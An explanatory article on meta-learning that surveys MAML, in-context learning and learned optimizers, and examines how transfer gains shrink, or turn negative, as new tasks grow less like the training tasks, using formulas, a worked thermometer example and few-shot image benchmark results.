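# How the gains of meta-learning fall off on dissimilar tasks, and whether any system improves itself without limit

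## What is meta-learning, and how is its benefit measured?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means training a system on many tasks so that it learns a new task from less data or with less computation. Ordinary machine learning carries nothing over from one task to the next. Vilalta and Drissi point out that a conventional learner run repeatedly on the same data produces the same hypothesis every time, however badly that hypothesis performs. A meta-learner changes how it learns with each task it trains on. How much this helps depends on how closely the new task resembles the training tasks. A more ambitious idea, nearly as old as the field, is that a system that can improve its own learning might also improve its ability to improve, and continue without limit.

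Someone who often rents cars spends the first few minutes in an unfamiliar one getting used to its clutch, brakes and mirrors. Over twenty rentals, the driver also learns what to try first, so the twenty-first car takes less getting used to. Researchers call the first kind of learning, which covers a single task, the inner loop. The second kind is the outer loop, which changes how the inner loop learns.

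*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) gives a standard technical example. Each task is a sine wave with its own height and horizontal shift. A small neural network is given a handful of points on the wave and must predict the rest. The inner loop adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to fit those points. The outer loop runs over many waves and adjusts the weights that the inner loop starts from. After this training, five points were enough for a good fit. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, the network could fill in the other half, so the outer loop had captured something about the periodic shape the tasks share.

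### Origins

In the diploma thesis *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) proposed that a system should view every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it. Schmidhuber added in the abstract, "Of course we do not want to stop at the first meta-level!" The experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference, and Schmidhuber judged the available computers too weak to make one likely. In a later report, *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, Schmidhuber said that a system could in principle improve its own learning strategy with no significant theoretical limit except finite hardware. Schmidhuber (2017) described the thesis as the first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI, though the thesis did not demonstrate such a system.

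Most later work took a narrower approach. Thrun and Pratt's *Learning to Learn* (1998) collected research on the subject, and in 2001 Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell showed that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, could serve as the outer loop for fairly large systems. Their outer loop was a fixed, human-written algorithm. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues observed in *Learning to Learn by Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent* (2016) that networks that modify their own weights are perhaps the most general approach, but that this generality makes their learning rules very difficult to train.

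### Three things an outer loop can learn

Most of the evidence on transfer concerns systems whose outer loop produces initial weights, an ability to learn from context, or an update rule.

The best-known method for learning a starting point is the one Finn and colleagues introduced with the sine waves, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). Write $\theta$ for the starting weights and $f_\theta$ for the network that has those weights. A task $\mathcal{T}_i$ comes from a distribution over tasks, $p(\mathcal{T})$, and has a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}_i}$, a number that is larger the worse the network does on the task. The inner loop takes one or more steps of gradient descent. With a single step, it is

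$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}_i}(f_\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The step size is $\alpha$, and $\theta_i'$ are the weights after adaptation to task $i$. The outer loop looks for the starting weights that minimize $J$, the loss *after* this step, summed over tasks drawn from $p(\mathcal{T})$:

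$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}_i}(f_{\theta_i'}).$$

It does so by gradient descent as well, with its own step size $\beta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta J(\theta).$$

The inner step uses a few examples from the task, and the outer step uses fresh examples from the same task, so a starting point scores well only if the adapted model works on examples it wasn't adapted on. Because $\theta_i'$ depends on a gradient, the outer update involves second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Finn and colleagues tried a first-order version that omits them, and it performed about as well.

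This objective differs from that of ordinary pretraining, which lowers the loss at the starting point itself. Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn illustrate the difference with a toy problem in *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*. The model has one weight, $x$, and must learn two tasks. The first task's loss has its minimum at $x=5$ and the second's at $x=100$, but to the left of $x=50$ the second task's loss slopes so gently that gradient descent makes little progress. Pretraining on both tasks settled near the first minimum and never learned the second task. MAML, with 25 inner steps per task, settled at about $x=85$, where the loss is high for both tasks but gradient descent can reach either minimum.

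In-context learning does not change a system's weights. The system receives examples of the new task as part of its input, and its later outputs depend on them, as when a language model continues a pattern after a few samples in its prompt. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, built an early version from an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one, so it could work out its last error. After training on 128 quadratic functions of two variables, it needed about 35 examples to approximate a new one. Its error jumped each time the function changed and then fell again. Hochreiter and colleagues wrote that it could do this for any quadratic function, though they drew all the coefficients, in training and in testing, from the same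 range.

The remaining option is to learn the update rule. Gradient descent changes each weight by a fixed multiple of its gradient. A learned optimizer replaces that formula with a small trained network $g$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_\phi(\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t), h_t).$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, $\phi$ is the optimizer's weights, which the outer loop trains, and $h_t$ is the optimizer's memory of earlier gradients. According to KDnuggets' summary (2017), Andrychowicz and colleagues used a two-layer LSTM that takes the gradient for a single weight and returns the change to that weight. They trained such optimizers to minimize simple quadratic functions, train small image classifiers and generate images in a painter's style.

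### Few-shot tasks and task distributions

Much of the evidence comes from few-shot image classification. In an $N$-way $K$-shot task, the learner gets $K$ labeled examples of each of $N$ classes (the support set) and must then sort new images (the query set) into those classes. A 5-way 5-shot task supplies 25 labeled images, and random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

A fair test must use tasks that the system has not trained on, which here means tasks with new classes. The mini-ImageNet benchmark has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, with 600 images each. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) used the common split of 64 classes for meta-training, 16 for choosing between versions of a system and 20 for the final meta-test. They averaged each result over 600 randomly drawn test tasks.

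Tasks built from those 20 classes are new, but they come from much the same distribution as the training tasks, because the photographs share a source and format and the classes were split at random. An out-of-distribution task is one that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, recommend repeating every measurement on such tasks, because good results on new tasks from the training distribution are little evidence of good results outside it. In the sine-wave example, Finn and colleagues drew heights between 0.1 and 5. A wave of height 3.7 belongs to that distribution even though it may never have come up in training, while a wave of height 20 or a square wave falls outside it.

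Theory draws the line in the same place. Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, a chapter first written for Thrun and Pratt's book, models the learner's surroundings as an environment: a probability distribution $Q$ over tasks $P$. The learner picks a hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$, a set of candidate solutions in which it will search whenever a task arrives. The error of that choice is

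$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) = \int \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathrm{er}_P(h)\, dQ(P),$$

where $\mathrm{er}_P(h)$ is the expected loss of solution $h$ on task $P$. In words, take the best solution that $\mathcal{H}$ contains for each task, and average its error over the tasks the environment produces. Baxter gives a number of tasks, and of examples per task, beyond which a space with good solutions to the training tasks will very probably contain good solutions to new ones *from the same environment*. For tasks from anywhere else the theorem promises nothing. Baxter's own illustration is handwriting: a step that straightens slightly rotated characters helps with recognizing every character. It would ruin a task that asked how far the page was tilted.

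### Transfer gain depends on the baseline

"There is no absolute way to assess the quality of a learning algorithm," as *Sparse coding for multitask and transfer learning* (2012) puts it. The benefit of meta-learning is a difference between two learners. Call it the transfer gain: the loss of a baseline on a new task $\mathcal{T}$, minus the loss of the meta-learner, when both get the same data $K$ and the same computation $C$:

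$$G(\mathcal{T}) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{baseline}}(\mathcal{T}; K, C) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}(\mathcal{T}; K, C).$$

When the measure is accuracy, the subtraction is reversed, so that a positive number always means that meta-learning helped. Transfer decay is the fall in $G$ as new tasks become less like the training tasks. Some decay is usually expected, because a learner typically transfers better the closer its training tasks are to the new one (*Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning*, 2025). If $G$ drops below zero, the earlier training has made the new task harder to learn, which is called negative transfer. The driver from the rental cars would experience this in a small boat with a tiller, where pushing left turns the boat right. Finn and colleagues found negative transfer with simulated running robots, though in their conventionally pretrained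 baseline, which did worse on some tasks than a network with random starting weights.

A drop in a meta-learner's raw accuracy does not establish that its gain over the baseline has shrunk. Suppose the meta-learner scores 75% on familiar tasks and 50% on unfamiliar ones, while the baseline scores 65% and 40%. The unfamiliar tasks are harder for both, but the gain is still 10 points.

Both $K$ and $C$ matter when measuring the benefit. Hoppmann and Scholz distinguish sample efficiency, which counts examples, from adaptation speed, which counts training steps, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. The benefit also depends on how much data is available. In *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026), meta-learning's advantage over conventional deep learning was clearest when data for training or fine-tuning were scarce.

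The measured benefit of meta-learning depends on the baseline. The easiest baseline to beat is training from scratch, which can be stopped early or run until it converges. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) tests a classifier that must adapt to a new person, or a new session, from one open-close-relax motion. One from-scratch baseline trains for 3 passes over that data, and another for the 50 passes it needs to converge. A meta-learner that beats only the 3-pass baseline has saved training time. To beat the converged baseline as well, it must use something that the new data did not supply. Neither comparison counts the meta-learner's earlier training, which is worthwhile only over many new tasks.

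A stricter test also gives the baseline the earlier data. The baseline is pretrained in the ordinary way on the pooled data, then fine-tuned on the new task. This comparison matters most in practice, since fine-tuning a large pretrained network is the usual way to transfer knowledge to a new task. Babu (2025), in *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures*, argues for other methods in fields such as computational immunology and medical imaging, where there is too little data to train such a network. Learned optimizers are compared with carefully tuned, hand-designed ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared theirs with four standard optimizers, using the best learning rate for each one on each problem.

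On 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet, with test tasks from the training distribution throughout, MAML's gain runs from large to negative according to the baseline:

| Comparison | Baseline | Baseline accuracy | MAML accuracy | Transfer gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn and colleagues | Fine-tuning, result taken from earlier work | 49.79% | 63.11% | +13.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Pretraining, then a new final layer | 54.50% | 62.71% | +8.2 |
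| Chen and colleagues | The same, with data augmentation | 62.53% | 62.71% | +0.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | The same, with a final layer that compares directions | 66.43% | 62.71% | −3.7 |

Data augmentation means training on cropped, mirrored and recolored copies of the images. Chen and colleagues used it for MAML in all three of their rows, but the 8-point gain is over a baseline trained without it. The gain almost disappears when the baseline is trained with augmentation too. The last row, Baseline++, differs only in its final layer, which scores an image by the angle between the image's features and a stored direction for each class.

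*Meta-Baseline* (2020) changed Baseline++ step by step and raised its accuracy on the 1-shot version of the test from a reported 51.75% to 59.19% without any meta-learning. The last step, a different standard optimizer with new settings, added 5.6 points, which is more than many published gains for meta-learning.

Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, tried to remove such differences. They gave pretraining and MAML the same network and optimizer, trained both until they stopped improving, and compared them on 21 few-shot benchmarks. They measured the gap in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Statisticians conventionally call a value of 0.2 small. To measure each benchmark's diversity, they recorded which weights of a fixed reference network matter most to its predictions on each task,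 then averaged the distances between these profiles. Pretraining led by 0.09 on average on the less diverse benchmarks, and MAML led by about 0.1 on the more diverse ones.

Those averages are close to zero partly because large differences cancel. In one set of Miranda and colleagues' comparisons, MAML beat pretraining by one standard deviation on pictures of aircraft but lost to it by 1.2 standard deviations on pictures of flowers. Which method did better depended on the tasks, even though both used the same network, optimizer and amount of training.

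## Why does the benefit shrink as tasks become less alike?

A meta-learner starts a new task with assumptions learned from earlier ones. If they fit the task, it can learn a lot from a few examples. Otherwise, it has to use some of its data to correct them, and it may perform worse than a learner that started without any. A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how large both effects are.

### A worked example

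Each task is to estimate a room's true temperature from thermometer readings that vary around it with variance $\sigma^2 = 1$. The training rooms' temperatures average 20 degrees, with variance $\tau^2 = 0.25$, so nearly all are within a degree of 20. The new room's temperature is $d$ degrees away from 20, and the learner gets $n$ readings there, with average $\bar{x}$.

A learner with no earlier experience simply reports $\bar{x}$. Its expected squared error is $\sigma^2/n$, which is 0.25 for four readings. The meta-learner has worked out from the training rooms that temperatures cluster around 20. Statisticians call such knowledge a prior. The estimate that does best on average over rooms like these mixes the prior with the readings:

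$$\hat{x} = w\,\bar{x} + (1-w)\cdot 20, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

With four readings $w$ is one half, so the estimate lies midway between the readings and 20. Its error has two sources. Noise in the readings now counts only with weight $w$, which contributes $w^2\sigma^2/n = 0.0625$. But the estimate also moves part of the way toward 20 whether or not the room is like the others, which puts it off by $(1-w)d$ on average. The expected squared error is therefore

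$$E(d) = w^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (1-w)^2 d^2 = 0.0625 + 0.25\,d^2.$$

In a perfectly average room ($d = 0$) this is four times better than the 0.25 of the learner without a prior. In a room at 22 degrees it is 1.0625, more than four times worse. To find where the prior stops helping, set $E(d)$ equal to $\sigma^2/n$ and solve for $d$:

$$d^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+w}{1-w} = 2\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

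The squared break-even distance is twice the variance of the training tasks plus the noise variance divided by the number of observations. Here that is $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$, a distance of about 0.87 degrees. The transfer gain fits in one line:

$$G(d) = (1-w)^2\left(2\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} - d^2\right).$$

| Distance from the average training room | Error with the prior, as a share of the error without it: 4 readings | The same: 100 readings |
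|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 96% |
| 0.87 | 100% | 104% |
| 2 | 425% | 152% |

Down each column, the gain falls with the square of the distance. Across the top rows, it also falls as the data increases, even though the room is just as typical. Averaged over rooms like the training rooms, the prior removes a fraction $1-w$ of the error, which is half with four readings and about 4% with a hundred. So an experimenter who gives the new task plenty of data may find almost no benefit and be unable to tell from that result how dissimilar the task is. More data also limits the damage in the 22-degree room, but it slightly shrinks the break-even distance, from 0.87 to 0.71 degrees.

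Even within the training distribution, the prior helps on average but not in every room. If the temperatures follow a bell curve, about one training room in twelve is more than 0.87 degrees from the average, and in those rooms the prior makes an estimate from four readings worse.

The example artificially keeps the weight $w$ the same whatever the readings are. After a hundred readings that average 22, a sensible person would conclude that this building is different and drop the prior. Trained networks do not reliably do so. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) taught networks to predict the remainder when a whole number between 0 and 99 is divided by a fixed number, the modulus, with each modulus as a separate task. They used Meta-SGD, a version of MAML that also learns the step sizes, and compared the results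 with those of the same networks starting from random weights.

Meta-learning helped a great deal when the training moduli were odd and the test moduli even, all of them up to 40. With 20 examples, a meta-trained LSTM reading the numbers in binary had a mean squared error of 1.0, compared with 5.3 for the same network trained for ten steps from random weights. When the training moduli were 1 to 20 and the test moduli 21 to 40, the meta-trained network did worse than the random start, with an error of 99.4 compared with 45.8. All seven combinations of network type and input format did worse than the ten-step baseline on these larger moduli.

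The meta-trained networks did poorly even with more data. Given 100 examples, enough to cover every number in the range, the meta-trained LSTM had an error of 112.8 and the baseline 21.8. Bencomo and colleagues plotted an LSTM's predictions and found that it kept fitting curves like those of the training moduli, although the examples clearly followed a different pattern. The baseline did have an advantage in computation, since the meta-trained networks took only one step. With 20 examples, some meta-trained networks still did slightly better than a baseline limited to one step, but the binary LSTM did worse than that baseline too.

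### What theory can guarantee

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no outer loop, however clever, can learn expectations that suit every task. Suppose a rule labels each of three objects 0 or 1, and the learner sees two of the labels. Of the rules that fit those two labels, half give the third object a 0 and half a 1, so any method of guessing is right half the time when averaged over every possible rule. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) reviews the general result that, averaged uniformly over all problems, all learning algorithms do equally well on inputs outside the training data.

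Learning from past problems which algorithm to use does not get around the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert points out that this is itself a supervised learning problem, with the earlier problems as its data, so the theorems apply to it too. Cross-validation, the standard way to choose between algorithms, picks the one that did best on data it had not trained on. Averaged over all problems, picking the one that did worst on that data would work just as well.

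However, real tasks are not drawn uniformly from all possible tasks. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint consider a finite set of equally likely problems. They state that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over the set if and only if shuffling any problem's outputs among its inputs always gives a problem in the set. A set of smooth landscapes fails this condition, because shuffling a landscape's heights produces noise. Igel and Toussaint conclude that practical classes of problems are unlikely to meet it.

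*Meta-Learning and representation learner* (2024) concludes that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to meta-learning, because a task distribution is not uniform. That is right, but Wolpert had already objected that non-uniformity alone doesn't establish which algorithm to use. An algorithm does well to the extent that it matches the distribution of problems it meets. A non-uniform distribution makes a transfer gain possible, but whether a given meta-learner gets one depends on whether its training tasks were non-uniform in the same way as the new ones. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues similarly, from the philosophy of induction, that one can justify a learning algorithm relative to a model the user supplies, but not from data alone. In meta-learning, the earlier tasks supply much of that model.

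Real tasks have quite a lot in common, according to Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure structure by compression, meaning how short a program can reproduce the data. Real datasets compress well, whereas almost all datasets drawn uniformly at random are incompressible, and no learner can beat guessing on those. Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of advertising clicks and flight delays into pictures, fed them to networks designed for photographs, and still proved useful limits on the networks' errors.

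This is good evidence that some regularities hold across unrelated fields, but it is limited as an explanation of transfer gain. Goldblum and colleagues found the same preference for simple patterns in language models with random weights, although larger and better trained models showed it more strongly. A baseline that has never seen an earlier task therefore already benefits from this preference. The outer loop has to add more specific knowledge, which suits fewer tasks.

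Baxter, in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), puts numbers on the guarantee for new tasks from the same environment. The learner draws $n$ tasks from the environment $Q$, with $m$ examples of each, and chooses a hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$ from some family. Write $\hat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal{H})$ for the average error of the best solutions in $\mathcal{H}$ on those examples. If $n$ and $m$ are large enough for the richness of the family, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

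$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) \le \hat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon$$

for every $\mathcal{H}$ in it. The sizes are clearest for a neural network that computes $k$ features from $W$ shared weights and has a separate final layer for each task. For a fixed accuracy, the number of tasks must grow in proportion to $W$, and the number of examples per task in proportion to

$$k + \frac{W}{n}.$$

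A single task must supply enough examples to learn all $W$ weights. As more tasks share this work, the number of examples needed from each falls to about $k$. A new task that can use the learned features also needs only about $k$ examples. When $W$ is much larger than $k$, as it usually is, each task needs far fewer examples than it would alone.

The guarantee has three limits. First, a person chooses the family of hypothesis spaces, which Baxter calls the hyper-bias, and the learner can't use a space outside it. Second, the guarantee covers only the average error across tasks, and Baxter notes that this allows very bad results on particular tasks. If the average error is 0.05, up to a tenth of the tasks could have an error of 0.5. Third, the average weights each task by the probability that the environment produces it, so the learner could fail completely on a kind of task that turns up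 once in a million draws without any visible effect on $\mathrm{er}_Q$.

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, extends the analysis to new tasks from a different environment. The quantity of interest is the gap between the average loss on the training tasks and the expected loss on the new ones. For independent tasks and examples,

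$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{2s^2 D} + \sqrt{\frac{2s^2\, I(\theta; Z_{1:n})}{nm}} + \sqrt{\frac{2s^2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(W_i; Z_i \mid \theta)}{nm}}.$$

The constant $s$ limits how widely the loss can vary. $D$ measures how far the data distribution of the training tasks is from that of new tasks, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The other two terms measure overfitting. One depends on how much information the shared parameters $\theta$ hold about all the training data $Z_{1:n}$, and the other on how much each task's own parameters $W_i$ hold about that task's data $Z_i$. More tasks and more examples can shrink these two terms. The first term, which measures the mismatch between tasks, contains neither $n$ nor $m$, so training on more tasks of the old kind doesn't reduce it. In the thermometer example, $D = d^2/2$ for two rooms that differ by $d$ degrees, and the mismatch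 term grows in proportion to $d$.

This is an upper bound, so a large value doesn't prove that the learner will do badly. It also applies to the raw gap in loss, not to the fall in transfer gain over a baseline.

### Where MAML beats ordinary training

Even within one environment, an inner loop is worth using only for some collections of tasks. *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2022) compares MAML with ordinary training on the pooled tasks, in a setting where the starting point each method produces can be calculated exactly. The tasks are linear regressions, half easy and half hard. A task is hard if gradient descent converges slowly on it.

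Both methods settle on a weighted average of the tasks' solutions. Ordinary training puts most of the weight on the easy tasks, because their losses are steeper. MAML puts it on the hard ones, since a single gradient step will solve an easy task even from far away. (Huisman and colleagues' one-weight model ended up at 85 for a related reason.) Collins and colleagues then compare the excess risk of the two, which is the error after one step of adaptation beyond that of the best model for each task:

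$$\frac{\text{excess risk of ordinary training}}{\text{excess risk of MAML}} \approx 1 + \frac{R^2}{r_H}.$$

$R$ is the distance between the centers of the hard and easy solutions, scaled for the number of dimensions, and $r_H$ is the variance of the hard solutions. MAML's advantage is large when the hard solutions form a tight cluster far from the easy ones. If the hard solutions are widely scattered, no single starting point is close to most of them, and the ratio falls toward one. The formula assumes that there are many more examples than dimensions, and that the hard tasks are much harder than the easy ones but still learnable.

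In image experiments by Collins and colleagues, meta-learning also helped more when the tasks were more alike. They used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In their hard tasks, a network had to tell apart five characters from the same alphabet after seeing one example of each. When the hard training tasks came from five alphabets and the hard test tasks from five others, MAML scored 81.2% on the test tasks and ordinary training scored 45.2%. When the training tasks used only Sanskrit and the test tasks only Bengali, which is a similar script, the scores were 95.4% and 45.8%. MAML's advantage rose from 36 to almost 50 percentage points. The change of test alphabets may account for part of that increase, although ordinary training's score barely changed.

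A second experiment tested on one kind of hard task, 20-way 1-shot problems on small photographs, and varied how often that kind appeared in training. When these problems made up 99% of the training tasks, MAML scored 21.7% on new ones, against 9.5% for ordinary training. When they made up 1%, the scores were 11.8% and 8.2%. MAML's advantage fell by more than two-thirds because training rarely included tasks of that kind.

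### What trained networks carry over

*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) tested how much a network trained with MAML changes when it adapts to a new task. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues trained a network with MAML on mini-ImageNet. At test time they froze every layer except the last, so that the inner loop could change only how the network combined its features. This lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 61.0% on 5-way 5-shot tasks and from 46.9% to 46.3% on 1-shot tasks. When no layers were frozen, the layers below the last one still barely changed. Their outputs before and after adaptation scored above 0.9 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, while the final layer's scored below 0.5.

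Raghu and colleagues then removed the final layer too, leaving a network that adapts nothing to the new task. It classifies a new image by how closely its features match those of the labeled examples. This method scored 62.2% on the 5-shot tasks, while the same procedure with an untrained network's random features scored 43.2%. Training therefore added 19 points, practically all of it by improving the features.

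Features that separate dogs from cupcakes will also work for other everyday objects, but a new task may depend on differences that those features discard. The final layer cannot recover that information, which is one reason transfer weakens as tasks become less alike. Raghu and colleagues used test classes from the same datasets as the training classes, where reuse works best. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites results for a MAML variant called BOIL, which adapts the lower layers and keeps the final one fixed. BOIL beat MAML when the test images came from a different dataset, which suggests that relying on reuse hurts performance once the image domain changes.

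A meta-learner can also fail to learn how to learn at all. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, give the example of judging how far an object on a table has turned from its standard position. Each object is a task, and the labeled examples show what its standard position is. With only 50 training objects, a network can memorize all 50 standard positions, recognize the object in each picture and ignore the labeled examples. Its training error will be excellent. Faced with an unfamiliar object it is lost, because the standard position appears only in the examples that it has learned to ignore. Yin and colleagues define complete memorization as the case where the prediction $\hat{y}^*$ carries no information about the task's data $\mathcal{D}$ beyond what the test input $x^*$ and the trained parameters $\theta$ already determine:

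$$I(\hat{y}^*; \mathcal{D} \mid x^*, \theta) = 0.$$

This differs from ordinary overfitting, since the network does well on new pictures of the old objects and fails only on new tasks. In the experiment, MAML had a squared error of 5.39 on 15 new objects. Yin and colleagues cut that to 2.26 by penalizing the amount of information in the weights that the inner loop doesn't change. Storing 50 standard positions takes more information than learning to read them off the examples, so the penalty discourages memorizing.

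Few-shot image benchmarks normally avoid the problem by shuffling the labels. A character may be class 3 in one task and class 17 in the next, so the network has to use the examples to identify its class. When Yin and colleagues gave each Omniglot character a fixed label in training, MAML scored 7.8% on new 20-way 1-shot tasks, where random guessing gives 5%. With the penalty it scored 83.3%. On mini-ImageNet with fixed labels and five examples per class, MAML scored 41.6%, worse than the 51.0% from matching each image to its nearest labeled example. This is negative transfer, and fixing the labels was enough to cause it even though the test classes were no further from the training classes than usual.

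Adaptation can make performance worse. In *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Deleu and Bengio (2018) trained simulated robots with MAML to run at various target speeds, then compared each robot's performance before and after one step of adaptation to a given speed. The step generally helped, but it made a two-legged runner clearly worse at target speeds from 0.6 to 1.1 and a four-legged one clearly worse from 0.6 to 1.6. These ranges included some training speeds. The unadapted robot already performed best at these speeds, so adaptation had little room to improve it. MAML's objective allows this harm because it measures only average performance after adaptation. Deleu and Bengio tried adding a requirement that adaptation improve performance on nearly every task, but in early experiments this didn't reduce the harm much.

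In Deleu and Bengio's plots, the robot performed worse as the target speed moved further outside the training range, but the difference in its performance before and after adaptation stayed roughly constant. The starting point suited distant speeds less and less, while adapting from it remained about as useful. Deleu and Bengio did not include a robot trained from scratch, so their results don't show how the total gain from transfer changed.

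### What would slow the decline

Under the break-even rule, training on more varied tasks should extend the benefit to less similar ones. If the training rooms had varied with variance 4 instead of 0.25, the break-even distance with four readings would be 2.9 degrees instead of 0.87. The error in the 22-degree room, which the narrow prior more than quadrupled, would instead fall by 6%. But the average reduction over rooms like the training rooms would drop from 50% to 6%, because a prior that allows for almost any temperature adds little information about a particular room.

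Larger systems may avoid part of that tradeoff, since varied tasks can reveal patterns that a narrow set doesn't, and some in-context learners begin to solve new tasks only once their training tasks are varied enough. But the kind of variety matters. Liu also analyzes systems that are trained on a broad set of tasks and used on a narrow part of it, and finds that adding weakly related tasks has limited benefit and can even loosen the guarantee. Bencomo and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on different groups of alphabets from Omniglot and tested it on 20 others. It reached 55% accuracy after training on twelve ancient alphabets and 90% after training on five European ones, which matched the result from the full training set of 30.

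The other remedy is to learn something that holds for every task. Suppose that the thermometer reads 0.3 degrees too high in every room, and that the training rooms came with their true temperatures. A learner that finds the fault and subtracts 0.3 removes 0.09 from its squared error, whether the room is at 20 degrees or 40. Only a different thermometer would reduce this gain. Taking more readings wouldn't, because even a thousand readings from the faulty thermometer would still be 0.3 degrees too high on average.

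Designers often build such structure in by hand. Convolutional networks detect the same shapes everywhere in an image, which is useful for any alphabet, and researchers normalize the outputs of learned optimizers to keep their steps a reasonable size on unfamiliar problems. In the Omniglot experiment, training on the ancient alphabets alone, rather than all 30, lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 5 points and the transformer's by 34. After 200 steps from random weights, the convolutional network reached 74% and the transformer 12%. Measured against these baselines, the transfer gain fell from 21 points to 16 for the convolutional network and from 78 to 44 for the transformer. With the built-in structure, the gain shrank less, but there was also less for meta-learning to add.

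## Does few-shot image learning survive a change of image domain?

In few-shot image classification, researchers can change the kind of picture while keeping the form of the task fixed, such as five classes with five labeled examples each. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used networks that are small by current standards. When the pictures changed, meta-learners usually lost more accuracy than networks with ordinary pretraining. The size of the difference depended on how varied the training pictures were and how long each method trained.

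### From everyday objects to birds

Chen and colleagues trained networks on everyday objects from mini-ImageNet and tested them on 50 bird species from CUB, a collection of about 11,800 bird photographs. They compared MAML with three meta-learners that classify an image by comparing its features with those of labeled examples. Matching networks compare the image with every example, prototypical networks compare it with the average of each class, and relation networks also learn the comparison rule. The baseline was a network pretrained in the ordinary way on the same objects, with a new final layer trained on the 25 labeled bird pictures. Every method used the same 18-layer network.

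The baseline classified 65.6% of the birds correctly, more than any meta-learner. Chen and colleagues also tested the methods within each domain, on the same 50 species after training on other birds and on new objects after training on objects. The table gives each meta-learner's transfer gain over the baseline, in percentage points.

| Method | Birds to birds | Objects to objects | Objects to birds |
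|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 82.9% | 74.3% | 65.6% |
| Prototypical networks | +3.8 | −0.6 | −3.6 |
| Relation networks | +1.2 | −4.4 | −7.9 |
| Matching networks | +1.6 | −5.4 | −12.5 |
| MAML | +0.6 | −8.6 | −14.2 |

The first and last columns use the same test species, so the birds are equally hard in both. Training on objects instead of birds moved every meta-learner from slightly ahead of the baseline to well behind it.

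Unequal training may explain some of that change. The baseline made 400 passes over its training data, or about 2.4 million images for birds and at least 15 million for objects. The meta-learners trained on 40,000 tasks of 105 images in both cases, or 4.2 million images. The middle column is a better match for the last on this point, because both baselines trained on objects. The gains still fell by 3 to 7 points between those two columns.

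Chen and colleagues think the meta-learners did worse because they had trained only on learning tasks made from mini-ImageNet pictures, while the baseline trained a new classifier on the birds themselves. To test this, they had the meta-learners adapt more to each new task. MAML took 100 steps instead of a few, and matching networks got a new final layer trained on the labeled examples. Both improved substantially, especially on birds, so at least part of their deficit came from doing too little computation on the new task. Extra adaptation helped relation networks less, and it could make prototypical networks worse when the domains were close.

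Huisman and colleagues also compared the networks' features. They froze each trained network and trained a new final layer to tell all the test classes apart at once. Networks from ordinary pretraining did best in every comparison. This makes sense because pretraining has to separate all the training classes at once, whereas MAML needs only features that can separate five classes after a few training steps.

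Across methods and network sizes, these scores correlated with one-shot accuracy at 0.39 when the networks moved from objects to birds, and at 0.53 when they moved from birds to objects. Within birds, the correlation was only 0.07. Broad features seem to matter more after a change of domain, but even the highest correlation accounts for little more than a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Among the MAML networks alone, the correlation from objects to birds was strongly negative, although that result comes from only three network sizes.

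MAML also specialized to the amount of data in its training tasks. On mini-ImageNet, the more examples per class each training task had, the worse MAML did when tested with one example per class.

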